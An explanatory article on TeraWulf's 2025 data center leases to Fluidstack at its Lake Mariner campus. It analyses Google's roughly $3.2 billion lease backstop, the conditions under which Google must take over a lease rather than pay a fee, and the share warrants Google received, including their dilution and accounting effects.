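# TeraWulf's 2025 data center leases to Fluidstack, guaranteed by Google in exchange for share warrants

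## The companies and the leases signed in August 2025

TeraWulf is an American company that started as a bitcoin miner and now earns most of its revenue by leasing data centers to AI companies. Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that validate transactions on the bitcoin network, and they receive new coins in return. The business depends on cheap electricity and a large grid connection. TeraWulf, which has traded on Nasdaq since December 2021, found both at Lake Mariner, the site of a retired coal-fired power plant in Somerset, New York (the postal address is Barker). It began mining there in March 2022. TeraWulf's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), lists about 49,400 mining machines and 245 megawatts (MW) of mining capacity on the campus at the end of 2025.

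AI data centers need the same power and grid connection as bitcoin mines. According to BitcoinMiningStock, TeraWulf signed its first AI tenant, Core42, in December 2024. Core42, a subsidiary of the technology group G42, leased 60 MW of critical IT load for ten years. Critical IT load is the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overhead.

Fluidstack became the second tenant in August 2025. Gary Wu and César Maklary founded the company at Oxford University in 2017. It builds and runs clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models. Its customers include Character.AI and Black Forest Labs. *TeraWulf to host FluidStack in data centre* (Shih, 2025) calls it a "neocloud", an industry term for young cloud companies that specialize in GPUs.

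Both tenants hold colocation leases. The landlord supplies the building, power and cooling, and the tenant or its customers bring the computers. A landlord that signs such a lease before building usually has to borrow, and the lender depends on the rent for repayment. Fluidstack was eight years old, had no strong credit rating and was promising to pay rent for a decade. In its annual report, TeraWulf warned that a landlord cannot evict a customer merely for going bankrupt, and that a court may let the customer abandon the lease. The law caps the landlord's claim for future rent, possibly far below the sum owed, and the landlord would probably not collect even the capped claim in full. The landlord would still have to repay the debt on the building. Google's guarantee, which eventually reached about $3.2 billion, was meant to solve this problem.

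### Three buildings in five days

On August 13, 2025, Akela Data LLC ("Akela"), a TeraWulf subsidiary, signed leases to rent two planned buildings, CB-3 and CB-4, to Fluidstack. TeraWulf announced the leases the next morning, having rescheduled its quarterly earnings call to present them. TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025), which reported the deal to the SEC, gave the capacity as more than 200 MW and the contracted revenue as about $3.7 billion. Contracted revenue is the total rent, before expenses, that TeraWulf expects over the initial ten-year terms.

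Nazar Khan, TeraWulf's chief technology officer, said on the call that CB-3 is 42 MW and CB-4 is 162 MW (StatementDog, *Terawulf Inc (WULF) 2025 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2025). The total is 204 MW for the computers, or about 250 MW including cooling and overhead.

Somerset Operating Company owns the land under these buildings, part of about 621 acres it holds in the town. It leases about 43.5 acres to a TeraWulf subsidiary, which subleases them to Akela, and Akela leases the buildings to Fluidstack. A member of TeraWulf's management controls the landowner, according to the lease note in TeraWulf's 2025 accounts. The ground lease runs for 35 years from October 2024 and renews automatically. When it expires after any renewals, the buildings pass to the landowner. Even a fully extended Fluidstack lease would end more than a decade before the initial 35 years are up.

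Fluidstack also received 30 days' exclusivity on a third building, CB-5. Khan described CB-5 as a copy of CB-4 and said he was hopeful but that there was still work to do. TeraWulf's chief strategy officer, Kerri Langlais, told analysts that the economics and the Google guarantee would be the same as for the first two buildings.

TipRanks' *TeraWulf Inc Expands with New Data Center Lease* (2025) dates the CB-5 lease to August 17. TeraWulf announced it on August 18, four days after announcing its first Fluidstack leases. The building added 160 MW, bringing Fluidstack's total to about 360 MW and the contracted revenue to about $6.7 billion. Google raised its guarantee from $1.8 billion to $3.2 billion, and its potential stake in TeraWulf rose from about 8% to about 14%.

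Accounts of this third lease differ slightly. On August 14, TeraWulf mentioned only exclusivity, but on August 18 it wrote that Fluidstack had exercised an option to expand (TeraWulf, 2025). *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025), published by Fluidstack's law firm, Cooley, gives the same account as the August 18 statement. An option would have bound TeraWulf to lease the building at a set price, whereas exclusivity stops a landlord from dealing with anyone else for a time. The difference in wording seems to matter little, since Langlais had already told investors what the terms would be.

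The megawatt figures have also changed. Khan's numbers add up to 366 MW, counting CB-5 as an exact copy of CB-4, and the press release rounded this to about 360 MW. The annual report of February 2026 gives 378 MW. By August 2026 the company put CB-4 and CB-5 at 336 MW combined, so the extra capacity is in these two large buildings, while CB-3 has stayed at 42 MW. The calculations below use the August 2025 figures because the published revenue totals date from then.

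Akela agreed to pay the property broker CBRE a $30 million commission for CB-3 and CB-4, in installments partly due when the leases start. It agreed to pay about $20 million more if Akela and Fluidstack signed for further capacity by March 31, 2026, and they met that condition within the week by signing the CB-5 lease. The commissions total about $50 million, or 0.75% of the contracted revenue.

### Delivery dates and the supply of power

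TeraWulf planned to bring about 40 MW online in the first half of 2026, which matches the size of CB-3, and to finish CB-4 by the end of that year. It expected CB-5 to start operating in the second half of 2026. It completed CB-3 in early July 2026, and TeraWulf (2026) now expects to begin handing over CB-5 in early 2027.

Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building when that building is complete, and the ten-year lease term runs from then. A delay therefore postpones the rent but does not shorten the term. TeraWulf still has to pay interest in the meantime, and its annual report warned that tenants may have the right to terminate if construction runs late beyond specified thresholds. The contracted $6.7 billion therefore depends on TeraWulf delivering the promised buildings roughly on schedule.

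Power was the other constraint: in August 2025 Lake Mariner had 500 MW available, with another 250 MW awaiting regulatory approval. Including overhead, the three Fluidstack buildings and Core42's space together need more than 500 MW. Blockspace's *TeraWulf Q3 earnings* put the campus's AI leases at over 520 MW later in 2025, evidently including overhead. The site's bitcoin machines had 245 MW of capacity, and an analyst asked on the August 14 call whether TeraWulf would have to shut them down for Fluidstack. Langlais answered that about 200 MW was free in the near term and that she was optimistic about adding 250 MW within 18 months.

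A year later the additional 250 MW was still awaiting approval, and TeraWulf was converting parts of its mining infrastructure for the AI leases. EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026) reported that in the third quarter of 2026 leases brought in about 83% of the company's revenue, while mining receipts had fallen 69.5% in a year. ("HPC", for high-performance computing, is the company's term for its data center business.)

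### What Fluidstack pays

The published total of $3.7 billion over ten years averages $370 million a year. For the 204 MW of CB-3 and CB-4, that is about $1.81 million per MW per year, or $151 per kilowatt per month. Subtracting the August 14 totals from the August 18 totals gives the figures for CB-5.

| | Critical IT load | Contracted revenue, ten years | Revenue with both extensions | Average rent per MW per year, initial term |
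| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CB-3 and CB-4 | 204 MW | $3.7 billion | $8.7 billion | $1.81 million |
| CB-5 | 160 MW | $3.0 billion | $7.3 billion | $1.88 million |
| All three | 364 MW | $6.7 billion | $16 billion | $1.84 million |

Rounding could explain why CB-5's rent per MW appears about 3% higher than that of the other two leases. If the two totals are each rounded to the nearest $100 million, CB-5's share could be between $2.9 billion and $3.1 billion, and its rent between $1.81 million and $1.94 million per MW. This range is consistent with TeraWulf's statement that all three leases have the same economic terms.

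Fluidstack pays about the same per megawatt of critical IT load as Core42, though it leased six times as much capacity. Blockspace reports that Core42's leases cover 72.5 MW and are worth $1.1 billion. Assuming that sum covers the initial ten years, Core42 pays $1.83 million a year for each of its 60 MW of critical IT load. Dividing by the full 72.5 MW gives only $1.52 million, but that capacity includes overhead, so the figure isn't comparable with Fluidstack's.

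These are averages, and the rent rises every year. TeraWulf did not state the rate of increase in its August announcements, but the totals suggest about 3%. If rent grows by 3% a year, including through the extensions, the second ten years bring in 1.344 times (1.03^10) as much as the first ten. CB-3 and CB-4 would earn $3.7 billion and then $4.97 billion, or $8.67 billion in all, which is close to TeraWulf's figure of $8.7 billion. Core42's scheduled payments, in the accounts, also rise by 3% a year from 2028 to 2030. If 3% is right, Fluidstack's rent for CB-3 and CB-4 starts at about $323 million a year and reaches about $421 million in the tenth year.

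The contract is a modified gross lease. In a gross lease the landlord pays the property's running costs out of the rent, in a net lease the tenant pays them on top of the rent, and in a modified gross lease the two split them. Here Fluidstack, the tenant, pays for all the power in addition to the rent. TeraWulf forecast a power price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for the second half of 2025. At that price, 250 MW running around the clock would cost about $110 million a year. Fluidstack also bears the risk that electricity prices rise.

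Because TeraWulf would not pay for power, it expected to keep 85% of the rent as net operating income (NOI), which is rent minus property operating costs, property tax and insurance. On annual rent of $370 million, that is about $315 million, or $1.54 million per MW.

### How long the buildings take to pay for themselves

TeraWulf estimated the total project cost at $8 million to $10 million per MW of critical IT load. That comes to $1.6 billion to $2.0 billion for CB-3 and CB-4, and $2.9 billion to $3.6 billion for all three buildings. These figures exclude the computers, which TeraWulf does not pay for.

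This was more than TeraWulf had been paying. Its chief financial officer, Patrick Fleury, put the cost of the entire 60 MW Core42 build at about $430 million, or $7.2 million per MW. Khan said the larger Fluidstack project was more expensive per megawatt because TeraWulf had to deliver over 200 MW in about the time it had allowed for 60, which takes far more labor at once, and because the design was heavily customized for Fluidstack.

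Dividing the cost by the average NOI gives the payback period:

- at $8 million per MW, 8 ÷ 1.54 = 5.2 years
- at $10 million per MW, 10 ÷ 1.54 = 6.5 years

The average somewhat overstates income in the early years, because rent starts low and rises. With a 3% escalator, the payback periods lengthen to about 5.6 and 6.8 years. Either way, the initial term covers the cost of construction with at least three years to spare, so TeraWulf does not need an extension to recover it. But NOI excludes interest, depreciation and leasing commissions. For a project that relies on borrowing, interest is by far the largest of the omitted cash costs, so the real margin of safety is smaller than these figures suggest.

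The 85% margin was also a forecast. In the second quarter of 2026, the reported margin on TeraWulf's data center leasing was about 28%, according to *TeraWulf's $940mn Loss Is Mostly an Illusion*. Fleury attributed the shortfall mostly to one-off fit-out work and spending on sites that did not yet earn rent, and put the underlying margin closer to 80%. At 80%, the simple payback on CB-3 and CB-4 becomes 5.5 to 6.9 years. A miss of that size would therefore do little damage, and the building cost matters more.

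TeraWulf and Fluidstack amended the leases in July 2026. TeraWulf agreed to contribute roughly $150 million toward fitting out the buildings for Fluidstack, in exchange for more than $300 million in additional rent over the remaining terms. The amendments also raised the contracted capacity, as management explained on the call transcribed in StatementDog's *TeraWulf Inc. (WULF) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

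### The $16 billion figure

Press accounts of the deal often give its value as up to $16 billion. TeraWulf's announcement did put that number in its headline, as what the leases could bring in with extensions. Each lease has two five-year extension options, and the $16 billion assumes that Fluidstack takes up both of them for all three buildings. (It also appears to be a generous rounding. If CB-5 follows the same pattern as CB-3 and CB-4, the total is about $15.7 billion.)

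The options belong to Fluidstack, which owes rent for ten years and may then leave. About $9.3 billion of the $16 billion, or 58%, depends on whether it chooses to stay past about 2036 and again past about 2041.

An option of this kind also works against the landlord, which the headline number does not reflect. If data center space in New York rents for much more in 2036 than the lease provides, Fluidstack will extend and TeraWulf will forgo the difference. If space rents for much less, Fluidstack can leave, or threaten to leave and bargain the rent down. TeraWulf therefore collects the published extension rent mainly when it could have found a tenant willing to pay more. This reasoning assumes that the leases fix the extension rent in advance. The arithmetic of the escalator suggests that they do, but TeraWulf omitted the leases from its August filing.

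It is hard to predict whether rents will rise or fall. TeraWulf warned in its annual report that more efficient AI models could reduce demand for dense, liquid-cooled data centers, and that new technology could make its customers' services obsolete. By 2036 the buildings will be ten years old, with a design based on 2025 hardware. But they will still be connected to two 345-kilovolt transmission lines, and a tenant with working machines inside has good reason not to move them.

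## What Google guaranteed, and what happens if Fluidstack defaults

Google's guarantee, which TeraWulf calls a backstop, applies if Fluidstack fails to pay its rent or becomes insolvent. Google guaranteed $1.8 billion for CB-3 and CB-4 and $1.4 billion for CB-5, a total of about $3.2 billion, or 48% of the $6.7 billion in contracted rent.

Management told analysts on August 14 that the first $1.8 billion was about half the rent and gave roughly six years of protection. The backstop would run for the full ten years but shrink every year, according to StatementDog. At the estimated starting rent of $323 million, rising 3% a year, $1.8 billion covers only about 5.2 years of rent. It equals about six years of net operating income, which may be how management counted. The amount is also close to the $1.6 billion to $2.0 billion that CB-3 and CB-4 were expected to cost. This is probably deliberate,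 since TeraWulf presented the backstop as support for the project's debt, which needs less cover as TeraWulf repays it.

Google's backstop covers the leases, not the bonds TeraWulf later sold to pay for construction. Google would owe nothing if TeraWulf missed an interest payment while Fluidstack was paying its rent.

Each building has its own recognition agreement, the contract among Akela, Fluidstack and Google that contains the backstop. TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025), an exhibit to the Form 8-K of August 14, is the template for CB-3 and CB-4. If Fluidstack defaults, Google either replaces it as tenant or pays a lump sum to be free of the lease, whereas under an ordinary guarantee it would pay whatever Fluidstack failed to pay. Google's freedom to choose depends on when the default happens and how much equipment is in the building.

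### From a missed payment to a default

Google can step in before a missed payment becomes a default. Akela must notify Google of any breach before it tries to end a lease. Google may then fix the breach on Fluidstack's behalf, though at this stage it doesn't have to. For unpaid rent, Google has 15 days from the notice to say that it will pay, then 30 days from receiving an itemized invoice to pay.

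Either a payment default under the lease or Fluidstack's insolvency triggers the backstop. Akela must then notify Google immediately, and Google has 30 days to verify that the event happened and decide what to do.

Breaches unrelated to rent do not trigger Google's obligation to pay. If Akela wanted to end a lease over such a breach, it would have to give Google 30 days' notice, and Google could choose to take over the lease. If Google declined, the recognition agreement would end and Google would pay nothing. Akela therefore has good reason not to evict a tenant that is still paying rent.

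### When Google must take over the lease

In principle, Google has two ways to respond to a default. It can let the lease end and pay Akela a termination fee, or it can pay the overdue rent and become the tenant. But it can choose the fee only if one of these conditions holds:

- the default happens after the first six years of the ten-year term
- the equipment installed in the building could draw less than half of a baseline amount of power

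Otherwise Google must take over the lease.

TeraWulf left this limit out of its summary in the Form 8-K, which presents the choice between the fee and the takeover as unrestricted. TeraWulf's *Leases*, a note to its 2025 accounts, also omits it. Most press accounts, including The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf, Fluidstack Expand AI Campus to 360 MW with Google’s $3.2B Backing* (2025), give only the backstop's dollar amount. Management alluded to the limit on the August 14 call, mentioning "early termination protections for the first 6 years" (quoted in AllMind's *WULF Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025)).

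The omission makes the backstop look weaker than it is. Going by the summary, Google could pay a lump sum to leave a busy building in year two, when the contract would actually require it to become the tenant. The six years also outlast TeraWulf's construction bonds, which mature in October 2030, because even CB-3, the first building finished, does not complete its sixth year until mid-2032. Until the bonds mature, Google can therefore choose the fee only for a building that is less than half equipped.

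The equipment test measures how much power the installed machines could draw if they were running, so machines that Fluidstack has switched off still count. The published form leaves the baseline blank, and the baseline's definition refers only to the first five years of the term, although the restriction lasts six. The form also doesn't say when to take the measurement. If Fluidstack's creditors removed machines soon after a default, the building might fall below half before Google had to decide, and Google could argue that the fee had become available.

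If Google does not choose within the 30 days, it is bound under the contract to the choice shown in the last column.

| What happened | End the lease and pay the fee? | Take over the lease? | Cover the rent and decide later? | If Google does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment default in years one to six, building at least half equipped | No | Yes | Yes | Google takes over |
| Payment default after year six, or building less than half equipped | Yes | Yes | Yes | Google pays the fee |
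| Insolvency in years one to six, building at least half equipped | No | Yes | No | Google takes over |
| Insolvency after year six, or building less than half equipped | Yes | Yes | No | Google pays the fee |

### Covering the rent while Akela pursues Fluidstack

The deferral option, in the fourth column of the table, lets Google postpone its decision if Fluidstack has stopped paying but is not insolvent. To do so, Google must pay the overdue rent and all further rent that Fluidstack misses. Akela keeps this money as if Fluidstack had paid it. In return, Akela must make commercially reasonable efforts to collect the debt from Fluidstack, including by suing, and give Google whatever it recovers.

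The deferral has no fixed time limit. It ends when Fluidstack becomes insolvent, Google misses a payment or Google chooses to end it. If Fluidstack has repaid everything by then, the default counts as cured and the backstop continues. If not, the 30-day period resumes where it stopped, and Google must take over the lease or, where the contract allows, pay the fee.

Google probably could not use a deferral to get past year six. If Fluidstack defaulted in year five and Google covered the rent until year seven, Google would probably still have to take over the lease, because the restriction depends on when the default occurred and the clock resumes as though the deferral had never happened. But if Fluidstack became insolvent in year seven, Google might argue that the insolvency was a new trigger and that the fee was now available. The contract does not clearly rule this out.

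### The termination fee and a share of Akela

If Google chooses to pay the fee, the lease ends at once. After the 30-day verification period, Akela has 45 days to send an invoice, and Google then has 15 days to pay it, so payment could come about 90 days after Akela's notice. Akela sets the amount, up to a maximum that depends on the date. Payment releases Fluidstack from the lease and Google from any further liability.

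The money goes directly into an account agreed with Akela's lenders. According to *Debt*, another note to TeraWulf's 2025 accounts, an affiliate of Google has also unconditionally promised the lenders' agent that it will pay the fee or make Google pay it. The lenders can therefore rely on this direct promise as well as on Google's contract with Akela.

In return for the fee, Google also receives a share of Akela equal to the fee divided by the total cost of developing the property and constructing the building, including financing costs.

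If a hypothetical building cost $1.5 billion and Google paid a fee of $600 million, Google would receive 600 ÷ 1,500 = 40% of Akela. Google would share in the profits if Akela found a new tenant, but otherwise it would have spent $600 million on a stake in a company with an empty building.

Google's share of Akela could be much larger early in a lease, because the backstop roughly matches the expected cost of construction. If the fee starts near the full backstop and Fluidstack fails before installing many machines, Google could end up with most of Akela, in effect buying the building for roughly what it cost to build. The lenders would be well protected, but TeraWulf's shareholders would lose much of the property.

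The formula also seems to count the cost of only one building, although the stake is in Akela, the landlord of all three. If CB-3 cost $400 million and Google paid a hypothetical fee of $200 million for it, Google would receive half of a company that also holds the much larger CB-4. That would be a strange result to intend, so the parties may have dealt with it elsewhere.

### Google as the new tenant

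If Google takes over, it has 15 days to sign a novation agreement, which replaces Fluidstack with Google as the tenant. If anyone fails to sign, the contract treats the agreement as signed. Google must pay the overdue rent within 15 days of an invoice and is liable for all later rent. It also acquires Fluidstack's rights under the lease, including the options to extend. It is not responsible for Fluidstack's earlier breaches unless they concern payment.

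However, Google may not have to remain the tenant for the full term, because the novation agreement gives it an early termination right. TeraWulf has not published the terms of that right.

Fluidstack's customers may have expensive machines in the building when Google takes over. The recognition agreement protects customers whose contracts with Fluidstack require at least 200 MW, along with the owners of their equipment. Google must offer them up to 12 months' continued use of the space, or less if the initial lease term ends sooner, at a commercially reasonable rent. It must also:

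- let them remove their equipment
- keep liens off it
- accept liability for damage by its own staff

Google may not charge a customer for space that someone else is already paying Google for. Customers can enforce these promises even though they are not parties to the contract.

CB-3 and CB-4 together provide 204 MW, so a customer that used only Lake Mariner would have to take nearly all of both buildings to meet the 200 MW threshold. The parties may have had one very large customer in mind. But the definition does not mention Lake Mariner, so a customer with capacity at several Fluidstack sites could also qualify.

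Several clauses in the agreement suggest that the parties thought Google might own some of the machines at Lake Mariner, though they don't show that it does. Fluidstack must pay the replacement cost if its staff damage Google's machines, and Google can enforce Akela's own duties under the lease if the machines are lost or damaged. When a lease ends, Google has up to 120 days to remove its equipment. Google normally pays rent for that time, but Fluidstack pays if its default ended the lease, and nobody pays if Google has chosen the termination fee. Another clause gives Google four months to collect machines that it buys from certain other companies with equipment in the building.

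### Two invented defaults

Both examples use the invented $1.5 billion building. Fluidstack rents it for $25 million a month, with no annual increases, so the rent totals $3 billion over ten years.

In the first example, the building is full and Fluidstack pays for 25 months, then misses two payments in year three. Google does not cure the breach, and the $50 million in arrears becomes a payment default. The fee is unavailable, so Google can take over or defer. It defers, paying the $50 million and the next nine months' rent of $225 million while Akela sues. At the end of year three, Fluidstack becomes insolvent before Akela has recovered anything. Google must then become the tenant, with seven years and $2.1 billion of rent remaining.

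Google could thus owe as much as $2.375 billion, less whatever it earned from the building. Yet the published backstop for CB-5, which has about the same total rent, is $1.4 billion. The recognition agreement caps Google's liability at the termination fee only if Google chooses to pay that fee. If Google takes over the lease instead, the lease and the novation agreement determine what it owes. Presumably the early termination right lets Google leave for a payment that keeps its exposure near the published figure. If it does not, $3.2 billion understates what Google has promised.

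In the second example, Fluidstack pays its rent until it becomes insolvent halfway through year eight, with 30 months and $750 million of rent remaining. The insolvency means Google cannot defer, but it can now choose between the fee and the lease. Suppose the maximum fee at that date is $400 million, Akela charges all of it, and Google values the resulting 27% stake in Akela at $100 million.

The fee then costs Google a net $300 million. Taking over the lease costs $750 million minus the value of the space to Google, so it is cheaper than paying the fee if the space is worth more than $450 million, or 60% of the contract rent. (This ignores interest and the early termination right.) Google would therefore tend to keep the lease when data center space is valuable and hand the building back when it is not. If Google handed it back, Akela would receive $400 million instead of $750 million at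 a time when a new tenant was hard to find.

Fluidstack's insolvency could complicate this second case. Under the contract, the lease ends once Google chooses to pay the fee, but a bankruptcy court might not let it end that simply. However, Google's promise to pay is separate from Fluidstack's, and Google would not be the bankrupt company.

### What TeraWulf left out of the filing

The published form has four exhibits, and all of them are blank. One is only a map of the property. The other three contain much of what an investor would need to value the backstop:

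- **The schedule of termination fees.** The body of the agreement contains no dollar amount for the backstop, so the public cannot check the $1.8 billion against it or see how fast the cover shrinks.
- **The Fluidstack lease.** It defines payment default and insolvency, including how long Fluidstack may be late before the backstop applies.
- **The novation agreement.** It contains Google's early termination right. If Google could leave soon after taking over, at a low price, the six-year restriction would be worth much less than it appears.

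Companies may omit such exhibits if they offer to supply them to the SEC on request, as TeraWulf did. Lenders may well have seen them, but ordinary shareholders have to rely on the company's description.

TeraWulf also disclosed that Akela had signed two more recognition agreements, with unnamed providers of property for use in the buildings. These providers can cure Fluidstack's defaults and, in some circumstances, take over its leases. TeraWulf did not attach these agreements, so it is unclear whether Google or a provider would have priority if both wanted the same lease.

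### No backstop before a building is finished

Google's backstop for each building starts on the lease's commencement date, when rent begins. Google would not have to pay for an unfinished building if TeraWulf ran out of money or Fluidstack became insolvent during construction.

*The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, explains that if a large technology company's support begins only when rent payments do, bondholders bear the construction risk and the bonds are rated as high-yield debt. TeraWulf's bonds were likewise rated high-yield, with Moody's and Fitch placing them just below investment grade despite Google's backstop, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). Clifford Chance advises developers to obtain the guarantee when they sign the lease.

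Google's backstop takes effect as each building is completed. The completion of CB-3 brought the first part into effect, but the much larger CB-4 and CB-5 were still under construction in August 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf’s AI Leasing Revenue Reaches 71% as Data Center Shift Accelerates*.

Until a building is ready, its lenders depend mainly on TeraWulf's promise to fund completion. They also have a claim on the warrants Google received for the backstop, which are rights to buy TeraWulf shares. If TeraWulf became too weak to finish the buildings, its shares would probably fall, and the warrants would lose value just when the lenders needed them.

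## The warrants and Google's possible 14% stake

In exchange for Google's backstop, TeraWulf gave Google warrants to buy newly issued shares for one cent each. On August 13, 2025, TeraWulf issued warrants for 41,011,803 shares, under one agreement for CB-3 and another for CB-4. The CB-5 lease a few days later added about 32.5 million, for a total of about 73.5 million. Buying all the shares would cost Google about $735,000. At the end of June 2026, TeraWulf valued the warrants at $1.8 billion.

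Google received warrants for about 23 shares for every $1,000 it guaranteed, for the first two buildings and for CB-5. But TeraWulf's share price rose sharply between the two announcements, so the CB-5 warrants were worth much more per guaranteed dollar. The companies probably settled the rate before the price rose, since management told analysts on August 14 that CB-5 would have the same terms.

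### When Google can exercise the warrants

TeraWulf's filing on the first two leases includes the form of warrant for CB-3 and CB-4. Google can exercise each warrant from the day the building's lease starts, or from an "Outside Completion Date" if that comes first. The unpublished Fluidstack lease apparently defines that date.

The outside date protects Google against construction delays. It also seems to let Google take the shares for a building that TeraWulf never finished, even though Google's backstop for that building would never have started. Once the exercise period begins, TeraWulf cannot cancel the warrant.

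The CB-3 and CB-4 warrants expire on August 13, 2030. The CB-5 warrant has matching terms and probably expires at about the same time. Google's backstop continues until about 2036, so Google can collect its whole fee in roughly the first half of the backstop period. The form does not require Google to return any shares if it later pays a termination fee to leave a lease.

If Google has not exercised the warrant by the time it expires and the shares are worth more than a cent, the warrant converts automatically through a "net exercise", in which Google pays with some of the shares instead of cash. At an average price of $15, it would give up about 27,000 of the first 41 million shares.

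Until Google exercises the warrants, it has no votes and receives no dividends. The warrant form adjusts the number of shares for stock splits and stock dividends but not for cash dividends, so a large cash dividend would give Google a reason to exercise early. If another company bought TeraWulf, Google would be entitled to whatever it would have received as a shareholder.

Before the exercise period, Google may transfer a warrant only to one of its own affiliates, except for pledging it to TeraWulf's lenders. These limits end when the exercise period begins, subject to the pledge. Google could still resell the shares only if the resale were registered or exempt under US securities law.

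### Where the 14% comes from

TeraWulf described the first warrants as about 8% of the company and the full set as about 14%. These percentages are consistent with the 439,517,040 shares listed in the warrant form, about 47 million more than were then outstanding. The form doesn't explain the difference. The higher number probably includes shares that TeraWulf already expected to issue, since its employee share plan and older warrants account for about 34 million of the gap.

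Google's percentage is its new shares divided by the total after it has bought them. On the contract's count, that is 73.5 ÷ (439.5 + 73.5) = 14.3%. The first 41 million alone come to 8.5%. Using the shares actually outstanding gives a higher figure in 2025 and a lower one in 2026:

| Share count used | Shares before exercise | Google's stake if it exercises everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract's count | 439.5 million | 14.3% |
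| Outstanding, August 13, 2025 | 392.2 million | 15.8% |
| Outstanding, November 7, 2025 | 418.7 million | 14.9% |
| Outstanding, June 30, 2026 | 498.9 million | 12.8% |

The November count comes from TeraWulf's (2025) third-quarter results. The stake shrank in 2026 mainly because TeraWulf sold about $1.2 billion of new shares. The warrants do not protect Google against ordinary share sales, which dilute its stake along with everyone else's.

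As of August 2025, the warrants had given Google no TeraWulf shares or votes. Google could not exercise any of them until a lease tied to them began, and the first was still 11 months from starting. Some press reports that month nevertheless called Google TeraWulf's largest shareholder, and Sherwood News' *TeraWulf jumps on Google’s increased 14% stake* described Google as having acquired the additional 32.5 million shares.

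### More shares if the notes convert

Google does have protection against dilution from certain convertible notes, which are debt that the holders can exchange for shares. Whenever TeraWulf issues shares to these noteholders, the number of shares under Google's warrants grows in proportion:

new number = old number × (439,517,040 + shares issued to noteholders) ÷ 439,517,040

The adjustment covers $500 million of notes from October 2024 and any notes issued in connection with the Fluidstack deal, which almost certainly include the $1 billion of notes that TeraWulf sold later in August 2025. At the conversion rates in TeraWulf's (2025) quarterly report, the 2024 notes would become about 59.0 million shares and the 2025 notes about 80.5 million.

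If all the notes converted into shares, the multiplier would be 1.317, and Google could buy about 96.8 million shares instead of 73.5 million. By the contract's count, its stake would still be 14.3% (96.8 ÷ (439.5 + 139.4 + 96.8)). Existing shareholders would bear the dilution from both the notes and Google's additional 23 million shares.

This is an upper estimate, because TeraWulf can repay converting noteholders partly or wholly in cash, and only shares it issues count toward the adjustment. In addition, holders of the 2025 notes cannot convert freely until June 2031, after Google's warrants expire, although they can convert sooner if the share price stays above about $16 for long enough.

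The adjustment also gives Google a reason to wait before exercising its warrants. It increases the number of shares Google can still buy, so it probably wouldn't apply to shares Google had already bought.

### What the warrants cost other shareholders

If Google had exercised all its warrants in August 2025, a 1% stake in TeraWulf would have shrunk to about 0.84%, and TeraWulf would have received almost no money. Based on the contract's share count, TeraWulf's total value would have had to rise about 17% (73.5 ÷ 439.5) for the other shareholders to break even.

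Investors evidently thought the deal was worth the dilution. TeraWulf's shares rose another 13% before the market opened on August 18, and Sherwood News put the gain at 84% over a week and 98% over a month. Shareholders were far better off even after allowing for the dilution. It is unclear how much of the gain came from Google's backstop, because investors were also pricing in $6.7 billion of contracted rent.

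TeraWulf first recorded the warrants at $515.5 million. A cash fee of that size would equal about 16% of the $3.2 billion Google guaranteed and 7.7% of the contracted revenue. At the 85% margin TeraWulf expected, the three buildings would earn that much net operating income in about 11 months.

The usual argument for paying such a fee is that it makes borrowing cheaper. The construction bonds total $3.2 billion and run for about five years, so each percentage point off the interest rate saves about $160 million over their life. The backstop would have to lower the rate by about 3.2 points to recover $515.5 million from interest savings alone. Because the savings arrive later than the cost, the required reduction is closer to 4 points.

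That is a large reduction, but conceivable for a tenant as young as Fluidstack. Bloomberg Law reported that Google's name drew investors to the bonds, with orders of more than $10 billion, over three times the amount on offer. It is impossible to say what rate TeraWulf would have paid without Google, or whether it could have borrowed $3.2 billion at all. If it could not, it makes more sense to compare the warrants with the profit from the whole project, and by that measure they look cheap.

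But TeraWulf promised a set number of shares, so the fee rises with its share price. In June 2026 those shares were worth $1.8 billion, and to cover a fee that large, the guarantee would have to lower TeraWulf's interest rate by more than 11 percentage points a year, which is implausible. Shareholders who had held on since August 2025 had also made large gains by then, but they would have kept more of them if the fee had been a fixed amount of cash.

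TeraWulf seems to have found a better arrangement since. Google is also supporting TeraWulf's 2026 lease of a Kentucky data center to the AI company Anthropic. *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the finance chief, Patrick Fleury, said TeraWulf can recover the cost of that support from the tenant.

### Why a falling share price produces a profit

TeraWulf records the warrants as a liability and revalues them every quarter. Because the exercise price is one cent, each warrant is worth almost exactly as much as one share. When the share price rises by $1, the liability grows by about $73.5 million and TeraWulf reports a non-cash loss of that size, while a $1 fall produces an equal non-cash gain.

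Under US accounting rules, a company can generally treat a warrant as equity, and stop revaluing it, only if the warrant exchanges a fixed number of shares for a fixed price. Google's warrants probably fail this test because of the adjustment for convertible notes. A shortage of authorized shares does not explain why they are liabilities. TeraWulf had to record the conversion right in its August 2025 notes as a liability because of that shortage, but when it moved the right into equity on September 30, after increasing the number of authorized shares, it kept Google's warrants as liabilities.

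| Date | Warrant liability | Value per share under warrant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At issue, August 2025 | $515 million | $7.0 |
| September 30, 2025 | $840 million | $11.4 |
| December 31, 2025 | $845 million | $11.5 |
| March 31, 2026 | $1,061 million | $14.4 |
| June 30, 2026 | $1,817 million | $24.7 |
| September 30, 2026 | about $1,089 million | $14.8 |

(The figures for March and for both Septembers are calculations from the reported gains and losses. The last one assumes that Google exercised nothing during the quarter.)

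In the second quarter of 2026, the warrants accounted for $755.7 million of TeraWulf's net loss of about $940 million, according to The Block's *TeraWulf’s HPC leasing revenue jumps 52%, widening lead over bitcoin mining*. In the third quarter, the share price fell and the warrants produced a gain of about $728 million. EconoTimes reported net income of about $710 million on revenue of $76 million. Without the gain, TeraWulf would have lost about $18 million. Its adjusted EBITDA, a measure of operating profit that leaves out the warrants, was negative $12.8 million.

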